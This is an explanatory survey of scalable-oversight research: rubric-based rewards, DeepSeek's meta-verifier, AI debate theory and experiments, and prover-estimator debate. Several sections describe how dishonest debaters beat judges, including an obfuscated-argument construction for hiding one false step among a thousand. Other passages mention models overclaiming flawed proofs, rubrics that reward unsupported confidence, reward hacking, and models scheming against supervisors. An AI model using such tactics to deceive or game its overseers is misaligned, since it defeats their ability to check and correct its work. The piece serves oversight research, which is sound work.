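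Developers can combine rubrics with simpler checks. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents with a reward that is 50% rubric score, 20% format, 20% citation quality and 10% search use. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), ordinary software checks any criterion with a definite answer, such as a time or a multiple-choice letter, and a model judges only the fuzzy criteria.

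Models increasingly write the rubrics as well. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model writes criteria for its own training. *EvoRubric* (2026) adds a reviewer model that looks for six kinds of bad criteria, including those that reward length for its own sake or agreement with a user's false belief.

A rising rubric score is weak evidence that any of this works. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), a Google model graded a much smaller open model on 402 instruction-following tasks, split between training and testing, at a cost of about $12. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the training tasks, then declined. But the score measures how well answers satisfied the grader, which is also what the training rewarded.

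*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests whether model-written rubrics reward dishonest answers to questions that the available evidence cannot settle. In one medical example, the evidence included no trials on preventing infection and no probability that the treatment would prevent it. The rubric still scored an unsupported inference higher than an answer that made only claims the evidence supported, so a model trained with this rubric would learn to prefer the inference.

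*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, though it accepts that rubric-based training depends heavily on the quality of the grader. Both views could be right, since a model may learn well despite scattered errors in its rewards but still go wrong if its rubrics reward false confidence every time.

### Graders that check other graders

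The Chinese company DeepSeek has published a detailed method in which one model checks another's grading. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which formal proof checkers cannot read.

They first trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and predict its score. Mathematicians had scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier got more reward the closer its prediction came to their score. But if the mathematicians had given a proof 0.5, a verifier that also predicted 0.5 got full reward even if the problems it listed did not exist.

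Shao and colleagues therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the verifier was no longer rewarded for inventing problems. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it.

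The proof-writing model had to write a proof and then assess it. If the format was right, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gave itself, and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment. If $m$ is 1 whenever the model assesses itself correctly, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
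|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the model cannot solve a problem, the training rewards it more for admitting this than for claiming to have solved it. Without that training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them.

As the proofs improved, people found it harder to spot their errors, so DeepSeek automated the labels too. The verifier checked each proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on every analysis that reported a problem. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If none of the reported problems were confirmed, the proof was labelled correct. Unclear cases went to mathematicians or were thrown out. These automatic labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report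 that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

Mathematicians graded the final model's best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Because people checked the proofs, these results are good evidence that models can learn to do valid work from labels that other models produce, at least at a level mathematicians can follow.

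The labelling rule treats a proof as correct when no copy of the verifier finds a real flaw. If every copy misses a flaw, the flawed proof enters the training data as an example of correct work, and the next verifier learns to accept the flaw. Mathematicians can currently catch this by checking a sample of the labels, but they could not do so for proofs too difficult for them to follow.

### What developers are known to use

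Irving claims that every leading company does some version of scalable oversight, while *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented production use. These claims only appear to conflict, because Irving and the paper count different things as oversight.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving uses "scalable oversight" to mean any arrangement in which models supervise models as they become stronger. He counts constitutional AI and amplification, and says companies probably just show a model the result of a task and ask it to judge. By that definition, Anthropic published an example in 2022 and DeepSeek did in 2025. *Comprehension Audits* covers protocols that researchers have tested in limited settings, such as debate, and its standard is documented use in production systems. The Anthropic and DeepSeek papers describe research models, so they do not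 show how either company trains its main products. McAleese and colleagues likewise do not report that OpenAI used CriticGPT to train a released version of ChatGPT.

The public record therefore shows that developers have trained models on other models' judgements, but not how much of the training of today's leading systems works this way. Irving says only what he believes about that.

Irving's argument needs only the broad sense of the term. A company that keeps adjusting an AI grader until its scores improve is choosing an oversight method by hill-climbing, whether or not the method has a name. He expects simple self-critique to work on some fuzzy tasks but eventually break down, and thinks amplification and constitutional AI could both fail on arguments whose flaws no one can find. If companies mostly use looser methods than the ones researchers study, even good results for the formal protocols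 would be weak evidence about the systems those companies are building.

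## Debate between models before a weaker judge

In debate, two models argue against each other, and a judge who may know far less than either picks the winner. This differs from critique, where a model comments on an answer and nobody argues back. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on questions that people cannot answer or check alone.

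### The game

The original game has five steps:

1. Both models see a question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the debate and decides which model said the most useful true things.
5. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty.

The model trains by debating a copy of itself. Once it is trained, it can simply answer questions, without a debate.

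Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge had thought of neither point, but can weigh both after hearing them. The debate ends when neither side can say anything that would change the judge's mind.

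Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model's best strategy against a capable opponent is to tell the truth. The rules allow both models to give the same answer, so neither has to lie, but most experiments assign them opposite answers.

### What a weak judge can decide

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. At each step she has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob says which half is wrong.

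| Alice's claim | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|
| 4 primes from 0 to 7, and 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 1 prime from 8 to 11, and 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 1 prime from 12 to 13, and 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 is not prime, and 15 is | 15 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and that 15 is 3 × 5. Each step halves the range, so a debate about all the numbers with up to 1,000 binary digits (about 10^301 of them) needs only 1,000 steps.

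The general result assumes a judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Alone, the judge can settle only questions it can solve within that time. If one model offers it solutions, it can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check, a class called NP. If two opposing models debate optimally, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. PSPACE contains NP and is almost certainly much larger.

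The proof extends the formula that Leike and colleagues used to explain recursive reward modelling. Alice can win if she has a first statement such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a further statement by her, and so on, that makes the judge say yes:

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

Here $q$ is the question, the $x$'s are the statements and $H$ is the judge's verdict. Every problem in PSPACE can take this form with a polynomial number of statements.

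Optimal play is a strong assumption because each side must find the best statement every time. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know the true count for each half. For numbers with 1,000 binary digits, the counting method that the paper cites would take about 2^500 operations, which no computer could ever perform. Even if Bob picked the false half 99.9% of the time, he would get through all 1,000 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Once he makes a mistake, Alice can win by telling the truth for the rest of the debate.

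Training may not teach the models to play well. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer need to, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again. They hoped that nearly optimal play would also be honest, but called this "far from a solid argument". The theorem also replaces the human judge with a computer program, so it doesn't show whether people are good enough judges. People may reject a true argument because it conflicts with what they already believe.

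"AI safety via debate" tested near-optimal play in a very simple game. The judge was a small neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, searching thousands of times before each move. The liar had to name its false digit at the start. Without that rule, accuracy was 74.4%.

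### Making honesty affordable

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses a problem with the original theorem, which could require an impossible amount of work from the honest side. In one version of the paper's protocol, Alice writes out her whole chain of reasoning, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs to do little more work than solving the problem properly would take, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is.

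Another version allows for disagreement between people. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because she predicts that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters examine that study, and Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to her prediction. The number of ratings needed grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures how much small errors in the individual judgements can change the final answer. If the answer is sensitive to small errors in a great many judgements, the method loses most of its saving in human ratings.

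These results require the correct answer to have a supporting argument that people could check in full given enough time. Otherwise a dishonest debater may be able to use an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that the honest debater cannot feasibly find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that both debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and they list fallible human judgement as an open problem. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that proofs of this kind treat human judgements as the definition of correctness. A perfectly played debate before leading physicists in 1880 could therefore have wrongly confirmed that the aether exists.

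### Early experiments

Two early studies used short stories from QuALITY. The debaters could read the story and show the judge verified quotations from it, but the judge could not read it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used models as debaters and both people and models as judges. Both studies used consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, as the baseline.

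| Judges' accuracy | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges, human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Human judges, model debaters (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model judges, model debaters (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, judges did equally well with debate and consultancy. They suggested this was because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. In Khan and colleagues' stronger set-up, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

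The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believed the consultant would score exactly 50%, however much the consultant knew. According to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), the model judge in the Khan study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Its score of 54% is therefore about what one would expect. As the consultant becomes more persuasive, the score must get closer to 50%.

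There are good reasons to assign answers this way. Michael and colleagues meant the consultant to represent the worst case of training on human feedback, in which the model argues as hard for false answers as for true ones. Assigning equal numbers of right and wrong answers also lets researchers measure how judges handle each. But this setup is a poor guide to how well people would do with a model that usually knows the answer and says what it thinks.

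### How the baseline picks the winner

In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposed this as a way to get answers even from a model that might be scheming against its supervisors, provided that developers train the model to be as convincing as possible. The method works only if a model trained this way can argue for true answers more easily than for false ones.

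Akbir Khan objected that a judge who hears only one side cannot make the comparison that debate relies on. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge who heard only one of these arguments might accept it, without having to choose between the two. In the comments on the forum version of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger agreed that it was uncertain whether a model trained to convince would still argue for what it believes.

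*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of consultancy without any such training. It covered nine tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and mostly weaker models as judges. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task, but it reliably beat a judge answering the question alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

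When the model could choose its answer, it chose correctly on 88% of the questions about a text, 84% of the other written questions and 71% of those with images. On the questions about a text, judges reached more accurate verdicts with open consultancy than with debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with either method, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. But when the model had chosen a wrong answer, judges were much more likely to notice the error in a debate than in consultancy.

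A calculation with invented figures that follow this pattern shows how the ranking can reverse:

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy when the model's answer is right | 95% | 85% |
| Judge's accuracy when the model's answer is wrong | 20% | 60% |
| Overall, if the model is right 50% of the time | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Overall, if the model is right 88% of the time | 86% | 82% |

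A developer who assigns answers at random sees debate win by 15 points and adopts it. Another developer, who lets the same model choose, sees it lose by four points and keeps the simpler method. With these figures the ranking changes when the model is right 80% of the time. (Real figures would not stay fixed between the two tests. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against an open consultant's wrong answers than against assigned ones, probably because the model makes its own mistakes on harder questions.)

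The second developer's test is closer to normal use, but its score can hide a serious weakness. In the example, consultancy approves 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so a model trained on the verdicts would gain little by being right. Debate approves 85% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, a gap of 45 percentage points instead of 15. Debate therefore gives the model a much stronger reason to be right, despite its lower overall accuracy.

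Neither developer can settle the matter by finding out how often the model will be right in real use, because on tasks that people cannot check, the oversight method is meant to provide that information.

### People who have already seen the answer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of whether people could improve on open consultancy. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The worry was that people who had seen a capable model's answer would start out believing it.

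In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer with a probability, questioned GPT-3.5, and then answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. Each person's set included exactly three questions that the model had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants also read model-written arguments for both answers before the conversation, so their task somewhat resembled a one-round debate.

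The group that saw both arguments finished with 73% of answers correct, and the other group with 69%. The arguments had no significant benefit in the planned analysis. Participants overall scored 71%, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer the model gave.

On the questions the model got wrong, the people who had seen both arguments were more accurate. This finding was exploratory, but it matches what Kenton and colleagues found with model judges. Participants gave the right answer 72 times when the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 40 of those conversations, they had noticed the model's replies contradicting each other, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In 20, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. Participants would have fewer such opportunities with a more consistent model.

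The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar topics. They read GPT-4's argument for its answer, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For a Lojban translation, for instance, the list included a suggestion to look up the exact meaning of the word that GPT-4 had translated as "cry".

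The list did not help. People scored 73% with it and 74% without it. Ten others who researched the questions without seeing any AI output also averaged 73%, though their scores ranged from 50% to 90%. People in both main groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This also happened among the later participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

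These results are better evidence of how hard open consultancy is to beat than of how well debate works. The second study did not involve opposing arguments, and experts thought that only about 40% of GPT-4's research questions were likely to help. Both models are also old. Still, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

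They also reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Much of the gain may have come from people answering what they already knew and trusting the chatbot on the rest. This strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question its supervisor can.

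### Debate as a source of reward

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked whether debate helps a weak judge produce better labels for training a stronger model. In their debates, one model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the proposer. In both setups, the models are free to say what they believe.

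The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic could not help just by quoting text hidden from the judge. Each solution had a ground-truth label, which the researchers used to score the judge.

Their score, macro-F1, penalises a judge that approves nearly everything. It is the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the label is right when the judge uses it with what share of the cases that deserve the label receive it. If 75% of solutions are right, a judge that approves them all has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

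| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three pairs where debate helped, it reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving a wrong solution is the more harmful mistake in training, because it rewards the model for bad work. In the two Qwen pairs on code, adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no significant difference to the larger judge and made the smaller judge worse.

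Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairs to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Neither condition held in the two pairs where debate failed. The gpt-oss judge, for example, had worked through the solution itself in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but in 31% of them in debate. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions before relying on debate.

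The back-and-forth of debate added no measurable benefit. When the judge saw only the critic's opening position, the scores in the three successful pairs were statistically the same as in the full debate, and 94% to 99% of the verdicts were identical. The benefit therefore came from having an independent critic, much as with CriticGPT. The complexity results depend on long exchanges of claim and reply, so this experiment provides little evidence for them.

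It also measured only the accuracy of the labels, without training a model on them. Michael's *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an earlier experiment that did train models to debate, in which judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. That still doesn't show that debate makes a model more truthful when it answers questions by itself, which Michael described as the real goal.

Finally, Elasky and colleagues changed the judge and its instructions for the larger Qwen pair, using the same solutions and arguments each time. The original instructions told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased. A simpler version left out this and three other pieces of advice on reaching a verdict.

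| Judge and instructions | Open consultancy (macro-F1) | Debate (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 |

Debate scored almost the same in all four versions, but its lead shrank from 14 points to about two because the baseline improved. The larger judge is as strong as the debaters, so tests with the smaller judge are closer to the problem of supervising a stronger model. Even with the smaller judge, deleting a few instructions halved the lead. A team that spent far more time refining its debate than its baseline could easily adopt debate for an advantage it could have gotten from better instructions without debate.

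## Arguments whose flaw no one can find

Debate can expose a false argument only if the honest side can find the error in it. In experiments at OpenAI, people built false arguments so long that neither debater could say where the error was. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments and have no general way to deal with them.

### One fix after another

Beth Barnes ran debates on physics problems, judged by online workers who had passed a reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) lists the ways dishonest debaters found to win and how the researchers changed the rules to stop each one.

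| How dishonest debaters won | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| They dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Both sides state separate claims, and the debate moves to one disputed claim at a time |
| They made true claims that together gave a false impression | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| They used vague words and chose the meaning later | The opponent can question a copy of the debater that has not seen the later part of the debate |
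| They kept returning to the same question | A debater pays part of their score to choose the next question |
| They overstated probabilities | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, not for wins |

People cannot be copied, so a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could answer in the debater's place. The last change dealt with a subtler problem, overconfidence. Suppose the honest debater says a claim is 98% likely, which is correct, and the liar says 99.99%. The claim turns out true 98% of the time, and whenever it does, the liar looks slightly better.

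The researchers then found a tactic that none of these changes stopped. The dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument that sounded true, and the honest debater could only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. As Irving told 80,000 Hours, the dishonest debater could then say that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier, as a theoretical case in which the best moves are too hard for the debaters to compute. The trial-and-error experiments showed that people could create such cases on purpose, but they did not produce a fix.

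### One false step in a thousand

Suppose a liar defends a false conclusion with 1,000 steps, all of which have to be true, and exactly one is false. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because they worked out the answer another way, but neither knows which step fails. The judge has time to check 20 steps. If $m$ of $n$ steps are false and the judge checks $k$ of them at random, the chance of finding an error is roughly

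$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Finding no error is therefore almost no evidence that the argument is sound. A judge who first put the chance of a flaw at 50% should still put it at 49.5% after 20 clean checks.

Narrowing the argument down, as in the prime-counting game, doesn't help either. Bob could win that game because he knew which half of the range contained the false count, but here he has to guess which half of the argument contains the flaw. Ten guesses would narrow 1,000 steps down to about one, but all ten would be right in only about one debate in 1,000. In the other 999, the judge sees a true step and the liar wins.

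Random checks work much better on an argument that can survive some errors. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are false, 20 random checks have an 88% chance of finding at least one false step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust a large argument only if random checks would expose it if it were wrong, either because it is not too large or because its conclusion stays correct unless it has many flaws.

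A liar can construct this kind of argument without knowing where its flaw is. In Barnes and Christiano's formal version, the liar wants to defend a false statement F and picks a statement A that neither debater can settle. The liar then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in logic an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Exactly one claim is therefore false, and nobody knows which. The liar can split each claim again in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

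In physics, the liar instead chooses supporting claims that would probably be true if the answer were right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this strategy worked on every physics question they studied.

The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. When the team wrote out some honest physics arguments, each had around 30 claims with less than half of it written. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side on it. A dishonest opponent could also attack a long, true argument by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees one debater say that the steps hold and the other say that one of them is wrong.

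Sometimes the honest debater can explain why the liar's argument is suspicious. Suppose the liar claims that a very large number is prime, but it is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. The liar can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater could reply that searching for factors is known to be much harder than running the test, so failing to find one proves little. Barnes and Christiano therefore did not think this example would defeat debate in practice. In physics, though, an expert may distrust an argument because of an intuition built by solving many problems, and may have no way to show a layperson that the intuition is reliable.

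The experiments are good evidence that skilled people can build such arguments, but they don't show how often models would learn to. The team did not systematically test whether other experts could find the errors. In free-form debates, liars had so many easier tricks that the researchers could not tell how much these arguments added. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about a newer method, Barnes also said that her honest debaters might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence.

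The problem does more damage to the theory of debate. The original theorem showed that a weak judge could settle very hard questions, but it assumed perfect play. If the debaters have limited computing power, Barnes and Christiano argue, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the honest debater could have verified with its own resources. The doubly-efficient protocol of 2023 works within this limit and has one side write out the whole argument in steps that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can check may be far too long to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

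### Why other methods are exposed, and why tests may miss it

Irving says any oversight method could have this problem when developers use it beyond the point where people can reliably supervise. He doesn't think this is certain, but gives it "a pretty good shot".

In amplification, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is splitting a question into smaller ones, some of which the model cannot answer. Suppose copies of a model each check one of the 1,000 steps. Every step looks plausible, so each copy approves its step, and the model learns to give the false conclusion. Barnes noted that the supervisor can't always tell this case from a good split that led to the right answer without working through the whole tree of questions.

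With AI feedback, a single model grades the argument, and nobody has the job of objecting that there is probably an error somewhere. Irving describes a model that is good at producing evidence for a claim but bad at producing the counterevidence that should defeat it, so the claim is accepted by default. A grader that finds no flaw gives the argument a high score, and training then produces more arguments like it.

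Current models may be too weak at sustained argument to show the problem. Irving says they can manage only a couple of turns of slightly adversarial exchange before their accuracy decays, while people can debate for hours and make dozens or even hundreds of points. Tests are also often short. The debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) last three rounds, which leaves little room for an argument with hundreds of parts. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving wrote that experiments since the early work have been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem".

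*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 post from Google DeepMind, provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that models trained by debate on maths problems became more accurate as they earned more reward from the judge. If obfuscated arguments had been winning most of those debates, accuracy should have fallen. This is a reason to doubt that such arguments dominate debate training today, but Irving's claim is about models that can argue for much longer.

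In an online comment from his time at OpenAI, Jan Leike wrote that he did not understand why so many people had changed their minds because of obfuscated arguments. He saw no good reason to have expected debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling to keep working indefinitely. He also did not expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle for a while in alignment research, one of the tasks he cared about most. He aimed to align models that do such research at roughly human level, and he expected to need other techniques as well.

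Leike and Irving could both be right, because a method may work well enough to train a useful research assistant and then fail on that assistant's successors. Leike's comment therefore offers little reassurance if a developer keeps using the same method after its models have passed human level, which is the situation Irving worries about.

### Prover-estimator debate

A code reviewer can often tell that a program probably has bugs even when they can't find one. If a programmer submits one enormous function with no tests, the reviewer can reasonably refuse to trust it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, based a debate protocol on this idea, in which the honest side can win by saying how likely an error is. They revised the paper in July 2026, after three new co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem.

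In the revised version, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice says whether a claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Bob's new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If this differs from his earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses by the same rule.
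5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. At the last level, a person judges the remaining subclaim, and the difference between the verdict and Bob's probability sets the final reward.

Bob's reward is always the opposite of Alice's. On average, her reward in each round is

$$\rho^{-k}\, a\,(v - p)$$

where $p$ is Bob's earlier probability, $v$ is the new value, and $a$ is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The number of levels still to go is $k$, so later rounds count for more. (The constant $\rho$ is greater than 1 and has to do with how fragile an argument can be.) Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger the more probability Bob gives to her answer.

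Suppose Alice uses the false argument with 1,000 steps, split into ten parts, each part into ten smaller parts, and each of those into ten single steps. Bob says that the conclusion is false and that exactly one of the ten parts contains the error, with equal chances for each. He therefore gives each part a 90% probability of being sound. In the next two rounds he gives each smaller part 99% and each single step 99.9%. These probabilities are consistent with one another, so Alice gains nothing from the comparisons. At the end, a person checks one step that Bob called 99.9% likely to be sound. If Alice said this was too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining case, so her average gain is zero even though Bob never found the error.

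But Bob could give the same probabilities if all 1,000 steps were true. An honest Alice would then gain only 0.001, and distinguishing that from the liar's zero would take a great many debates. The protocol needs a further condition to ensure that an honest Alice gains noticeably more than a lying one.

### The stability condition

An argument is *stable* if small doubts about its parts cannot add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The argument is $\rho$-stable if

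$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

however the errors are related to one another. A small $\rho$ means a robust argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that two-thirds of studies support. If there are 12 studies and eight support the drug, two of the eight would have to be wrong for it to lose its majority. Compare this with a chain of 12 steps that must all be true:

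| | Majority of 12 studies, eight in favour | Chain of 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Errors needed to change the conclusion | 2 of the 8 in favour | Any 1 of the 12 |
| Lowest error rate per item that could always change it | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| $\rho$ | 4 | 12 |
| Honest Alice's guaranteed reward if the debate has three such levels | 1/256 | 1/20,736 |

The last row comes from the main theorem, which has two halves. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, telling the truth earns her an average of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in a debate with $d$ levels, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. And whatever strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob limits her average reward to

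$$\frac{\text{share of questions she answers correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more computation. If Alice is right on 80% of questions, she can earn at most 80% of the honest reward plus the margin. Her best policy is therefore to answer correctly, as long as the margin is small enough.

Developers could also use Alice's average reward to detect failed training, because if she often gave wrong answers, it would stay below what she would earn by being honest. This would be valuable in a method meant for work that people cannot grade. But the check works only if Bob plays close to his best, because a poorly trained Bob might let a dishonest Alice earn as much as an honest one.

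The second half of the theorem holds without stability. When an argument is fragile, the protocol tends to reject it, whether it is true or false, so developers lose some correct answers but don't reward obfuscated ones. They could set $\rho$ high enough to accept fragile arguments, but the reward for honesty would shrink, and Bob would need much more computation to keep his margin below that reward. His work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so Alice can offer only a few at a time.

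The condition excludes long arguments in which every step matters. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a formal proof checker for the mathematical parts of an argument. But a proof checker can't check fuzzy arguments with the same structure. An argument that an AI system is safe, for example, might need to rule out every serious way the system could fail, and one mistake could overturn the conclusion. If so, the condition could exclude some of the alignment research that Leike hoped to supervise.

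Barnes praised the technical work on the 2025 version but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. She pointed out that it does not solve the examples in her original post. Her problem was how to tell a long honest argument from a long dishonest one. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting both, but that does not tell them apart. She saw more hope in two other possibilities. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, because most of what models know has a short, robust argument behind it. Or researchers might find a protocol that recognises when the debaters would know where any flaw was.

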